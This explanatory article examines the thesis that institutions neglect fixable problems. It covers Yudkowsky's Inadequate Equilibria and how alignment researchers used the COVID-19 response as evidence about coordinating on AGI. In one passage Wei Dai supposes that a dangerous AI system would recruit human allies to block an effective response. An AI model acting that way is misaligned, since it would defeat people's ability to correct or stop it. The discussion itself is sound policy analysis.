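# Civilizational Inadequacy and COVID-19 as Evidence About Coordination on AI

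## The claim before the pandemic that institutions ignore expert warnings

Civilizational inadequacy is the thesis that institutions predictably leave important, known and fixable problems unfixed, even when experts point them out. People who worry about artificial intelligence were debating versions of it by 2013, because much of their strategy depends on whether it is true. If governments and companies respond sensibly once a danger becomes visible, ordinary politics can probably cope with very capable AI. If they don't, someone else has to prepare well before they act. Several researchers later treated the handling of COVID-19 as a test of the thesis, most of which they had worked out before the pandemic.

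Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, which is separate from making it capable. Much of the early research on alignment came from the rationalists, the community around the internet forum LessWrong, who write a lot about probability, cognitive bias and the long-run dangers of AI. Coordination here means that governments or developers jointly restrain or steer the development of AGI, for instance by all agreeing to go slower than any of them would alone.

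### Whether elites would handle AI "just fine"

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on alignment, asked on LessWrong whether the world's elite decision-makers would navigate the creation of human-level AI "just fine" without special efforts by people like his colleagues. He laid out an argument for hope and credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument, and he warned that Shulman might not endorse the details either. It goes like this:

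1. If visible signals precede AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals probably will precede AI.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If elites take safety measures, they will navigate the creation of AI just fine.

There were grounds for each premise. For the first, governments had taken effective measures against asteroids and were putting large resources into climate change. Selfishness also seems to give people a reason to prevent AI disasters that it may not give them for climate change, since a runaway AI would hurt its builders too. For the second, performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved along smooth curves, and new insights often need years of refinement before they have much effect. For the last, leaders can find good experts with crude heuristics such as looking for Nobel prizes, early AI systems might help make later ones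 safe, and arms races can be overcome.

Muehlhauser noted that the argument is not deductively valid as it stands. It also needs all three premises to hold. If each premise has an independent probability of 80 percent, the route from signals to success has a probability of about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Things could still go well by some other route.

His own reply disputed every step of the argument. He wrote that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he had in mind the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. He saw a more than 10 percent chance that no visible signals would come before AI, and he expected any safety measures to fall short. Climate change appears on both sides of this exchange, as a problem that elites spend heavily on and as one that they have botched. Either reading is defensible, because nobody had fixed in advance how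 much to expect of elites.

In *Elites and AI*, a follow-up that collected other people's views, Muehlhauser (2013) gave his current answer as "probably not". He said the collection represented no particular group and proved little. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected elites to try to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late to matter. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was more hopeful. He thought it would become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AGI was coming. He also thought people would get to practise, because each difficult control problem would follow slightly easier ones in which failure would do slightly less harm. This fits a slow takeoff, in which AI goes far beyond human ability over years, much better than a fast takeoff, which would take days to months.

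Muehlhauser also wanted historical evidence. His list of possible analogies included nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, the 2008 financial crisis and the Spanish flu. MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to examine how policy-makers had handled events that partly resemble the invention of AGI, and promised beforehand to publish the whole email exchange. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (MIRI, 2013) summarizes the results. It was hard to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. Geomagnetic storms posed far too small a risk to belong in the same class as AGI, and the eradication of smallpox was only somewhat analogous. The Cuban missile crisis and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were studied so shallowly that MIRI declined to offer even initial thoughts on them. Sinick ended up optimistic, pointing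 out that states had used only two nuclear weapons in war although more than 10,000 existed.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at MIRI and the founding figure of the rationalist community, tried to explain why anyone should expect institutions to fail again, which a list of past failures doesn't do. *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from financial markets and separates three properties that people tend to confuse.

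A market is efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the average direction in which its prices will move. You may expect a share's price to fluctuate, but not to rise on average, because anyone who could foresee a rise would already have bought the share and pushed the price up.

A market is inexploitable if you cannot profit from its mistakes, even when you can see them. His example is housing. If a town's houses are plainly overpriced, a sceptic can refuse to buy one but cannot sell a particular house short (borrow it, sell it, and buy it back cheaper later). The sceptic's knowledge therefore has little effect on the price, and the error persists.

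Adequacy concerns whether a system achieves what people outside it care about. It always involves an exchange rate between two quantities, such as lives saved and dollars spent. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if somebody has already taken every obvious opportunity to do so, and inadequate at that rate if such opportunities remain.

The claim is that a system can be both inadequate and inexploitable. In a field where researchers chase citations and grantmakers chase prestige, a project that would save many lives but bring neither will not happen, however hard everyone works. One altruistic researcher can't fix this, because no grantmaker will fund the project. One altruistic grantmaker can't fix it either, because no qualified researcher will do the work. An outsider may therefore see correctly that the field is leaving lives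 unsaved and still be unable to do anything about it.

### The Bank of Japan

The book's leading example is monetary policy. Yudkowsky argued that the Bank of Japan had for years created too little money, costing the country trillions of dollars in real growth. Eminent economists, including Ben Bernanke, had explained the mistake in print, and Japanese governments had pressed the Bank to change course, but it persisted. In his view, nobody should be surprised that professionals at a central bank got this wrong, because only the Bank controls Japan's money supply, its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows, and a trader who understands the error can't profit from it when share prices already reflect it. He concluded that a non-economist could reasonably side with the critics.

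Yudkowsky then offered a test. In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank of Japan set out to create money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky wrote that real output, which had been falling, grew by 2.3 percent.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that Japan's real output had fallen only during the global recession that followed 2008. Output grew about 2 percent in 2013, and he saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over the Bank of Japan. Nor did Japan see substantial, sustained inflation before 2022, although the Bank was aiming for 2 percent a year.

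The Bank has since studied why it missed its target. In *Price Dynamics in Japan over the Past 25 Years*, its deputy governor, Uchida (2024), described the whole period as a battle with persistent deflation and with the zero lower bound, the point at which a central bank has little room left to cut interest rates. *The 2% Price Stability Goal Was Too Challenging*, a commentary from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, reports that the Bank's review partly attributed the failure to people in Japan basing their expectations heavily on past experience, which was of flat prices. The Bank's explanation of its own failure deserves some suspicion, but if it is even half right, the problem was harder than it looked from outside.

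This doesn't show that the old policy was right. Barnett did not think the Bank was wrong to print more money. Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog had persuaded Yudkowsky, called the figure of trillions excessive but maintained that the change had raised real output for a time. So Yudkowsky may have picked the better side in a dispute between experts. But the case doesn't prove that the mistake was enormous and the remedy easy, and the thesis depends on both, since it is about problems that are important and fixable. Yudkowsky also counted his own forecast as confirmed based on a mistaken trend, which he could have corrected by checking the official series.

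### Three causes of inadequacy

Yudkowsky groups the causes of such failures into three categories and illustrates most of them with one medical case. Some newborns cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. For decades the standard American formula used soybean oil as its only fat, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. He quotes a comparison in which 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, against 4 of 42 on fish oil. As late as 2012, only one American hospital could provide the fish oil formula, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

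One cause is that the people who decide are not the people who benefit. A large trial might have settled the matter, but those who could have run it had little to gain, because the credit in science goes mostly to whoever makes a discovery and much less to whoever confirms it at great expense.

Another cause is asymmetric information, where someone knows the crucial fact but can't prove it to the people who must act. Economists explain this with used cars. Sellers of good and bad cars all say their cars are sound, so buyers learn nothing from the claim. Expert warnings have the same problem. A minister hears from hundreds of people who all say their issue is urgent, and the one who is right may sound much like the rest.

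The last cause, which Yudkowsky considers the most important, is a bad Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Some situations have several, and people can get stuck in a poor one. For example, a buyer and a seller can each use an old website for classified advertisements or a better new one, but they trade only if they use the same site. In each cell, the seller's payoff comes first.

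| | Buyer on old site | Buyer on new site |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller on old site** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Seller on new site** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both would prefer the new site, but if both are on the old one, whoever moves alone drops from 2 to 0, so both reasonably stay. Moving is the better choice only for someone who thinks the probability *p* that the other will move too is above 40 percent, because only then is 3*p* > 2(1 − *p*). Once both have moved, they stay without being forced to.

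That last feature separates this trap from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the good outcome isn't stable. The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser quotes, saw a Prisoner's Dilemma in a race for superhuman AI between the United States and China. Suppose each country gets 3 if both go slowly and 1 if both hurry, while a country that hurries alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both hurry. A promise to go slowly does no good without some means of checking and enforcing it.

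Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, disputed the comparison with the bomb. If Germany had built the bomb first and conquered the world, somebody would have profited, but nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. In the game, this amounts to disputing the payoff of 4 for hurrying alone. If haste is so dangerous that hurrying alone is worth only 2, then going slowly together and hurrying together are both stable, as in the example of the two websites. Each side will go slowly if it thinks the other more likely than not to do the same. Much of the disagreement about whether coordination on AI is possible is about that payoff and whether both governments would believe it.

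### No fire alarm

Shulman's argument depends on signals that make people act. In another 2017 essay, Yudkowsky denied that AGI would give any such signals. He allowed that there might be plenty of evidence, but his argument was about how people respond to evidence when they are around others.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reacted 10 percent of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing even when the smoke made them cough. Everyone looks calm while checking whether the others are worried. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but that it works because everybody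 hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. As Grace (2021) puts it, he claimed that no development in AI short of AGI will create that sort of common knowledge.

Yudkowsky supported this with examples from the history of technology. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one three years later. If the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it so badly, a minister or a journalist has little chance of seeing it coming. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky conceded that plenty of people had said "fifty years" and been right. But he argued that the situation feels the same to the people working on a breakthrough whether it is near or decades away.

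The essay goes beyond the point about alarms with what he called the law of continued failure. According to this law, an organization careless enough to protect all its accounts with a nine-digit password will not become competent after the next theft, because an organization able to learn from the theft would never have chosen the password. Alignment researchers often put some hope in a warning shot, a limited disaster or near miss that shows a larger danger to be real. If the law holds, a warning shot does little good, and the first premise of the argument for hope fails even when the signals are clear.

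Grace found that real fire alarms don't work as Yudkowsky's essay supposes. People frequently ignore them, and in one experiment the participants kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang. She accepted that people are less cautious about risks when others are watching, but thought that fear of looking silly was only part of the reason. She therefore thought the lack of a single alarm mattered less than Yudkowsky claimed. People do leave burning buildings, often without any one signal that settles whether there is a fire.

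### Inadequate compared with what?

LessWrong readers of the book raised a more basic objection, that "inadequate" has no fixed baseline. Every murder is a death that someone could have prevented without spending anything, yet nobody concludes from a murder that civilization is inadequate, since preventing all murders might take pervasive surveillance and worse. The Bank of Japan resisted its government because the law made it independent, and independent central banks are generally a good idea. Perhaps a cleverer species could write a law that protects a central bank except when the bank is flagrantly wrong, but one can always imagine a species cleverer still. By that standard, humanity was already inadequate in the thirteenth century because it had not built AGI.

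Yudkowsky partly answers this in the book by defining inadequacy relative to strategies that people could actually pursue. He is interested in cases where many of those involved would prefer a better result but something systemic blocks it. This definition rules out judging institutions against imaginary geniuses, but a critic with hindsight can still nearly always describe a strategy that people "could" have pursued. A fairer baseline is a measure that identifiable experts recommended at the time, given what was then known, and preferably one that a comparable institution adopted.

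A baseline of that kind makes the thesis testable. The thesis would be weaker if institutions acted in time in most cases where experts broadly agreed and the stakes were high. Checking this requires counting successes, which attract less commentary than failures. The thesis would also be weaker if the neglected remedies, once tried, did much less than their advocates had promised, as may have happened in Japan. Large differences between countries facing the same danger with the same information would also be evidence against it, or at least against the word "civilizational".

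Evidence that institutions learn would also count against the claim, and Yudkowsky reports one such case. He used to illustrate inadequacy with infections from the tubes that hospitals place in large veins, which killed some 60,000 American patients a year although a five-item checklist could at least halve the number of infections. By 2015 he needed a new example, because hospitals had started to adopt the precautions and infections had fallen by 43 percent. It is a scandal that this took many years, but if institutions always kept failing, it would not have happened at all. For AGI the delay may be what matters, because a government that takes ten years to learn can deal with some dangers but is useless against others.

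How much a single episode should change anyone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the episode is under one hypothesis than under another. If an inadequate civilization would mishandle a given crisis 60 percent of the time and a reasonably competent one 30 percent of the time, a failure doubles the odds of inadequacy and a success cuts them to four-sevenths of what they were. These numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky never gave any. Saying that failure "shouldn't surprise us" commits him to very little, since competent institutions fail too.

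## How alignment researchers read the pandemic, 2020 to 2022

COVID-19 was a case both sides of this debate could use, and nobody had picked it to suit an argument. Experts had described the danger in advance, it came with some warning, and every government had to respond at about the same time. Between 2020 and 2022, several alignment researchers drew lessons from it about AGI, mostly in forum posts and chat transcripts. They broadly agreed that the response had gone badly but drew different conclusions from that, some of which could be right even if others are wrong.

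### Krakovna's test of slow takeoff

In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, asked in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* whether a gradual arrival of AGI would be safer than a sudden one. She called the post "fairly speculative". She used Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so life would already be changing very fast, but people would have some time to adjust before growth sped up further.

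People who find this prospect reassuring expect that institutions will be able to learn from experience with weaker AI systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all three opportunities and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them.

On learning from experience, she pointed out that governments had learned some useful things from earlier epidemics such as SARS, but that these lessons did not carry over well to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. AGI may likewise differ from weaker systems in some way that makes the methods developed for those systems fail.

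Krakovna wrote that experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years and that Western countries had at least a month's warning while the epidemic spread in China. Most of them didn't stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. She acknowledged that governments' responses varied a lot, but she worried that they had neglected cheap measures against a familiar danger, when the risk from AGI is less tangible and harder to understand.

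Krakovna recalled that people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before there was a consensus, and risk looking hysterical. She expected the same with AI, where people who dismiss the risk are often seen as prudent sceptics. People could also keep deciding that each new system isn't "real" AI. In a later comment, she imagined a world with a general-purpose robot in every home, where some owners would start to take the risks of AGI more seriously and others would remark that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

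This extends Yudkowsky's argument about the missing fire alarm to the scenario where warnings should be most plentiful. Krakovna wrote that unless better institutions exist by the time AGI arrives, it isn't clear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one. She allowed that rapid change might replace incompetent institutions with better ones, but it might also just produce chaos.

Other researchers questioned the comparison. Matthew Barnett thought the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, and Rohin Shah expected governments to have years for their decisions about AI rather than weeks. Krakovna refined her argument in reply to Barnett, separating how ready governments were before 2020, which bears on a slow takeoff, from what they did once the virus was spreading, which bears on a takeoff lasting months. A country can do badly at one and well at the other, so they are separate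 pieces of evidence. She added that she wasn't very confident in the analogy overall.

### Wei Dai's prediction about politics

Wei Dai, who in 2013 had expected elites to try to slow AI down, but too late, replied to Krakovna that AI risk would become politicized under the current political system, and that a dangerous AI system would then easily find human allies to help prevent an effective response. If he was right, building better institutions would require large reforms of democratic politics, which Dai doubted anyone could achieve. Political dysfunction is a well-known problem that many people already work on, so somebody would probably have found and applied any easy fixes. In the terms of Yudkowsky's book, Dai was describing a system that is both inadequate and inexploitable.

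Krakovna agreed that institutions are very hard to improve. She thought a slow takeoff might offer one new way to improve them, with the help of powerful AI that is not yet fully general, but she couldn't say how well that would work.

The pandemic had not changed Dai's or Krakovna's views much. Dai wrote that he had already been pessimistic and that COVID-19 had only given him a clearer picture of how coordination was likely to fail. When he asked Krakovna whether the pandemic had changed her overall view of the risk from AI, she called it a minor update, because the response had surprised her only mildly. A moderator who selected the post for wider attention on the forum, however, wrote that the American response to COVID-19 had been fairly important for modelling how the country might respond to AI.

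### Yudkowsky's main reason for pessimism

By September 2021 Yudkowsky thought humanity's prospects were dreadful, mainly because of technical difficulties rather than the pandemic. Early that month, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one of a group of mostly anonymous invitees asked whether his outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. "Technical difficulties," he answered, adding that he expected everyone to die even if the social situation were vastly better. He thought a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later, and that a handful of major governments could not do so either unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

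The questioner objected that this sounded like a coordination problem after all, since humanity was failing to agree not to build the AI. Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering a humanity with a telepathic hive mind. He had written fiction about a world that shut down all progress in its computing industry, but he thought Earth never would. He said the problem was technical relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination.

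That answer depends on an estimate of how much coordination is plausible. Someone who thought a worldwide halt was feasible could accept all of Yudkowsky's claims about the difficulty of alignment and still call the problem political. The record of governments is therefore secondary support for his view, because it rules out a halt as an alternative to solving alignment. A better response to COVID-19 would have made a halt look a little less far-fetched, but it would not have made alignment any easier.

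Yudkowsky thought that some leading people at the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them. At the urging of Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, he also warned that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, since people who think it impossible won't try. He had less faith in governments. When someone suggested stirring up public fear of AGI research, he answered that opportunistic officials might use that fear to justify building their own AGI first.

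### Ngo and Yudkowsky on what governments will do

The fullest argument about the pandemic took place in a chatroom on 14 September 2021, between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful alignment researcher. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated, and MIRI published the transcript. After over an hour on the theory of intelligent agents, Ngo asked how governments would respond to AI. He thought he could guess Yudkowsky's view but wanted readers to see it.

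Yudkowsky protested that nobody should expect him to know such a thing in any detail. He was sceptical of other people's happy scenarios, which seemed to him to come from a world with nicer politics and a completely different response to COVID-19. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's view ruled out deep cooperation between the United States and China before AI had caused any disasters. Yudkowsky agreed, because nothing of the kind had ever happened and he doubted any political forecast that required things to go better than they ever had.

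The best case Yudkowsky knew of was the restraint the United States and the Soviet Union showed during the Cold War. They provoked each other constantly, but both tried to avoid steps that could lead to a full nuclear exchange, and they installed a direct line between their leaders. He took this as the most that could be achieved and suspected that present-day governments could no longer manage it. By default, he expected governments not to react to AGI. He thought there would be about as much advance preparation as there had been for the 2007 mortgage crisis before any mortgages defaulted.

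He then used the pandemic as evidence of how governments behave when they do react. By his account, the US Food and Drug Administration responded by banning hospitals from running their own tests for the virus. He said nobody could have predicted that exactly, but the best rule he had found for forecasting such responses was that the government would react with astonishing incompetence and do exactly the wrong thing "in some unpredictable specific way".

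Ngo replied that one could draw another lesson, that governments will readily restrict new technology, at huge expense, when there is even a small risk of large harm. If so, the caution that delayed COVID tests might one day lead governments to delay dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky called Ngo's lesson absurdly optimistic. He thought Ngo had taken a massive failure and searched for the one abstract description that made it sound as though exactly the right thing would happen next time. When Soares cautioned Yudkowsky about attacking the person, Ngo explained that he had offered the lesson to suggest that Yudkowsky seemed to be picking out the pessimistic interpretations, and that it wasn't his main forecast.

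Yudkowsky then gave two reasons why the rival lesson fits the facts badly. Hospitals' in-house virus tests were well established, so the FDA was not restricting a new technology. The alleged harm was that some tests might give wrong results, but the official tests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were already giving wrong results, and the shortage of testing was about to do far more damage. He also argued that governments with the attitude Ngo described would have agreed on an effective worldwide ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful), which they had not done.

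Ngo asked in reply what could have led anyone to forecast that many countries would impose lockdowns of unprecedented severity. "Well, I didn't!" Yudkowsky said. He hadn't realized that lockdowns were an option, and had thought COVID-19 would spread unchecked. He added that the sentences in political history books are nothing like the ones people write when they imagine a problem being handled well. Ngo then moved the conversation to other questions.

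Yudkowsky's admission that lockdowns surprised him deserved more weight than the conversation gave it. He had recommended his rule because someone using it would not have been surprised by the ban on tests. But lockdowns were the largest thing governments did in 2020, and they ran against his general picture, since he had expected governments to do too little. The rule doesn't specify what mistake governments will make, so it can be saved by calling lockdowns a terrible mistake. But nearly any large government response will contain some serious error, so a forecast of unspecified error can hardly fail.

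Yudkowsky's other views are also in tension with his dismissal of Ngo. Later in the same conversation, he argued that bureaucracy holds back the modern economy more than the state of technology does, and he gave vaccines and house-building as examples of things people know how to do but aren't allowed to. That is close to Ngo's premise that governments readily obstruct new technology. They differ mainly in that Yudkowsky thought governments obstruct useful things and fail to obstruct dangerous ones, and his point about gain-of-function research is evidence for that.

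Readers of the transcript challenged Ngo on this point, and one said that a world matching his description wouldn't contain gain-of-function research. Ngo granted that if the opponents of new technology were even roughly rational, banning such research would be among their main priorities, and he noted that they had once won a ban that didn't last. But strong opposition had impeded nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering, and he thought that anyone who expected AI to escape it needed to argue for that. He did not predict that governments would ban every technology of this sort, or even the most dangerous ones.

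Another LessWrong writer drew much the same lesson about regulating AI. The writer argued that governments had put more than half of the world's people under some sort of stay-at-home order, and that a worldwide limit on manufacturing one product has more precedent than that. Advanced chips also come from a few very expensive factories, which states can easily control. A sceptic replied that the strong response to COVID-19 had faded quickly once it became a political fight. The writer answered that it had faded almost everywhere except China, so partisan politics explained this poorly, and that restrictions on manufacturing had probably tended to last longer.

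### The forecasts and their hedges

In its overview of the conversations, MIRI describes Yudkowsky as predicting that governments won't prepare for AI, coordinate around it or otherwise deal with it competently, but his own wording in the chat was more careful.

| Subject | What Yudkowsky forecast | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Governments in general | No more preparation or coordination for AGI, before anyone dies, than there was for the 2007 mortgage crisis before any defaults | Perhaps not above 50 percent, but by far the most probable of the equally vague possibilities |
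| Any one government, such as the American or British | No advance, coordinated reaction that is greater and more effective than the reaction to pandemics before 2020 or to mortgage defaults before 2007 | Above 50 percent |
| Talks between governments | Two governments somewhere on Earth might have a high-level discussion between two cabinet officials | "Maybe" |
| The United States and China | No deep cooperation on AI before it causes a disaster | Agreed with Ngo's guess that his view ruled it out |
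| The character of any reaction | Extreme incompetence, in a way that nobody can specify beforehand | The best rule he had found, with no probability attached |
| The time available | AGI kills everyone before self-driving cars become a commercial product | First "expect"; in November, "would very tentatively guess" |

Because he put the probability only just above 50 percent, one government preparing well would be weak evidence against him. He would be clearly wrong only if many did. The comparison with pandemics before 2020 is also vaguer than it looks, because governments had made some preparations for those. He put "reacted" in quotation marks, which suggests he thought those preparations amounted to almost nothing. If so, a fairly modest effort on AI would exceed them. But the effort must also be more effective, and people can argue about that indefinitely.

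The forecast about self-driving cars explains part of the disagreement, though it does not concern the competence of governments. Ngo had asked whether the Cold War was still the upper limit in a world that had gone through a century of change in ten years and grown ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect such a world before AGI killed everyone. Ngo was therefore asking what governments would do after years of upheaval and perhaps several warning shots, while Yudkowsky was describing governments much like those of 2021.

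### Second thoughts after Omicron

Krakovna reviewed her post after the Omicron variant appeared. She still endorsed it and had collected more examples. By her account, the British government had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant so as not to "cancel Christmas", although everyone knew by then that early lockdowns work better. Canada and Britain banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading there. She also complained that people had taken a long time to agree that masks and airborne transmission mattered. She noted that a laboratory origin for the virus remained possible, but she knew of no significant new initiative to ban gain-of-function research.

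Krakovna believed that governments had generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions get better at reading warning signs with practice. They might therefore learn something from disasters caused by narrow AI (systems built for a limited range of tasks). If she was right about Omicron, Yudkowsky's law of continued failure is too strong as a general rule. The hope is modest, though, because Omicron was another variant of a virus that governments had been fighting for almost two years. Krakovna limited her optimism to warnings that resemble earlier ones, and her original worry was about dangers that differ from what came before.

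### Christiano's update

Christiano had been more hopeful than Dai or Yudkowsky, so the pandemic had more room to lower his expectations. In 2019 he was about 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to the challenge of AI, and he lowered that estimate after COVID-19.

In June 2022 Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. One agreement was that even if there were a consensus that powerful AI is dangerous, there was a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. He called it wishful thinking to look at a story of disaster and assume that "we wouldn't let that happen", because humanity can bungle even very basic challenges, especially novel ones. He doubted that consensus would be enough, which goes further than Krakovna's third point, where she feared it would come too late.

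One reply accepted this but still saw a decent chance of a somewhat productive response. Governments had differed widely in early 2020, from the United States at the bad end to Taiwan at the good end. The writer guessed that a good early response was between one and two standard deviations above the median. On a bell curve, between one government in six and one in forty-four would do that well, which would make sensible policy unusual but achievable. The writer also thought that it could depend on something as specific as whether an adviser who understood the problem well was in place when the politicians started to panic.

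### Soares on failures with a common cause

In July 2022 Soares used the pandemic to fill a gap in his argument for expecting AGI to ruin humanity. He gave AGI a more than 90 percent chance of doing so within the lifetimes of people then living, because avoiding it would require many separate things to go right, including technical solutions to alignment, good decisions within the teams building AGI, and coordination across the world. But multiplying many modest probabilities gives a tiny number only if they are independent, and Soares knew that readers would object to assuming that they were.

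He agreed that they were correlated, and said the common factor was that the world is incompetent at nearly everything. His evidence was the American federal government, which he accused of banning private COVID-19 tests, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and warning citizens not to use it. He thought the hope that an AI warning shot would wake people up would make sense in a world that had responded competently to the pandemic, which was itself a warning shot.

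An example with invented numbers shows how the correlation can raise the chance of survival. Suppose survival requires passing ten tests, each with a probability of 50 percent. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all ten is about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity is competent and passes each test 95 percent of the time, and a 90 percent chance that it is incompetent and passes each 45 percent of the time. The chance of passing any single test is still 50 percent, but the chance of passing all ten rises to about 6 percent, nearly all of it from the case in which humanity is competent.

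Soares said that correlation between the problems helps, because however many he listed, his estimate of survival could not fall below the probability that he was wrong about humanity's competence. But the estimate then depends mostly on that probability. If evidence from the pandemic lowers the probability that humanity is competent from 10 percent to 5, the estimated chance of survival falls by about half. According to Soares, the one thing that could defeat his whole argument was humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it appeared to be about everything else. In October 2022 he made a related argument from the failure to stop gain-of-function research.

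Some readers disputed the examples. One argued that protective equipment was scarce in early 2020, so officials had a reason to discourage people from buying it, and that outsiders easily mistake a policy with unstated aims for stupidity. Another thought COVID-19 was too mild to count as a warning shot, since most of those who died were old and few politicians felt personally threatened. On this view, only something that killed a large share of working-age people would change how governments behave. Somebody replied that such an event would get people's attention but would probably come too late.

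### Different inferences from the same event

Krakovna, Christiano and Soares all used COVID-19 as evidence about how competent institutions are in general. How much this should change someone's estimate of humanity's chance of handling AGI depends on their starting estimate. Suppose a bungled pandemic doubles the odds that humanity is too incompetent to handle AGI. Someone who began at even odds, like Christiano, should then drop to a one in three chance of success, while someone who began at one in ten should drop to about one in nineteen. That is why Dai could agree with Krakovna's post and barely change his estimate. The inference also depends on competence being a fairly general trait, shared by health agencies and whoever ends up regulating AI. It would be weaker if the same governments turned out to have done some parts of the pandemic response very well and others very badly.

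A separate argument is that COVID-19 was the easier problem, so a government that failed at it has little chance with AGI. Krakovna hinted at this when she called pandemics the more tangible danger, and a participant in the discussion of Christiano's list stated it explicitly. People can picture how a virus spreads and what might stop it, and they had lived through earlier epidemics, including a very similar one. Good masks and closed borders cost far less than any comparable measure against AI, and a virus can't outwit the people fighting it. AI would also raise all the divisive questions that the pandemic did, as well as new ones, such as whose values the systems should have and whether they have rights.

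This argument holds only if AGI is harder to handle than a pandemic in every respect that matters, though it doesn't depend on competence being a single trait. The person who had defended Taiwan's example doubted that AGI was harder in every respect. Policymakers had often failed to grasp exponential growth, so the mechanics of a pandemic were less intuitive than they seemed. COVID-19 also threatened people and businesses more than it threatened states, some of which gained power. Some AI scenarios would visibly endanger the state itself, which might make a government try harder.

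Yudkowsky's rule about unpredictable mistakes also has a consequence for planning. If nobody could have foreseen the ban on hospital tests, nobody should rely on a plan that requires governments to do one particular sensible thing at the right moment. This holds even if governments are only moderately incompetent. But unpredictability alone widens the range of possible outcomes without making the average outcome worse. Lockdowns were as hard to foresee as the ban on tests, and a sudden, severe restriction on AI might be too.

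Dai's prediction about politicization differs from all of these because it includes a cause. It could come true even in a country with excellent civil servants, if its parties took opposite sides on whether AI is dangerous. It is also easier to check than a claim about competence, since pollsters can track whether voters of different parties increasingly disagree about AI.

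## The warnings of early 2020 and who acted on them

Krakovna, like most people who drew lessons for AI from the pandemic, assumes that experts gave clear warnings of COVID-19 and that governments ignored them. This is about right for the years before 2020. It is less accurate for the first weeks of the outbreak, when specialists disagreed about how deadly the virus was and how it spread, and some of those advising ministers preferred to wait.

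### Warnings before 2020

In September 2019, about three months before doctors noticed the virus, *A World at Risk* (2019) called for seven urgent actions to prepare for health emergencies. The report came from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had convened. It warned that a fast-moving airborne pandemic could kill up to 80 million people, according to a notice from CEPI, which funds vaccine development. The board also reviewed the recommendations that earlier panels made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016. According to NACCHO's summary for American local health officials, governments had carried out many of these poorly or not at all, making an effort during each scare and forgetting about it afterwards.

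The British and American governments had also rehearsed for an influenza pandemic. Britain's Exercise Cygnus in 2016 and the American exercise Crimson Contagion in 2019 both exposed serious gaps in preparedness.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's public hearing on 30 November 2023 that British planners had assumed the government would deal with the consequences of a pandemic rather than try to suppress it. He objected to the suggestion that there had been no plan. There was one, but it was for a different strategy from the one ministers chose. The inquiry found that his department had given misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. Ministers therefore had specific reassurance from their own officials, along with a general warning from outside.

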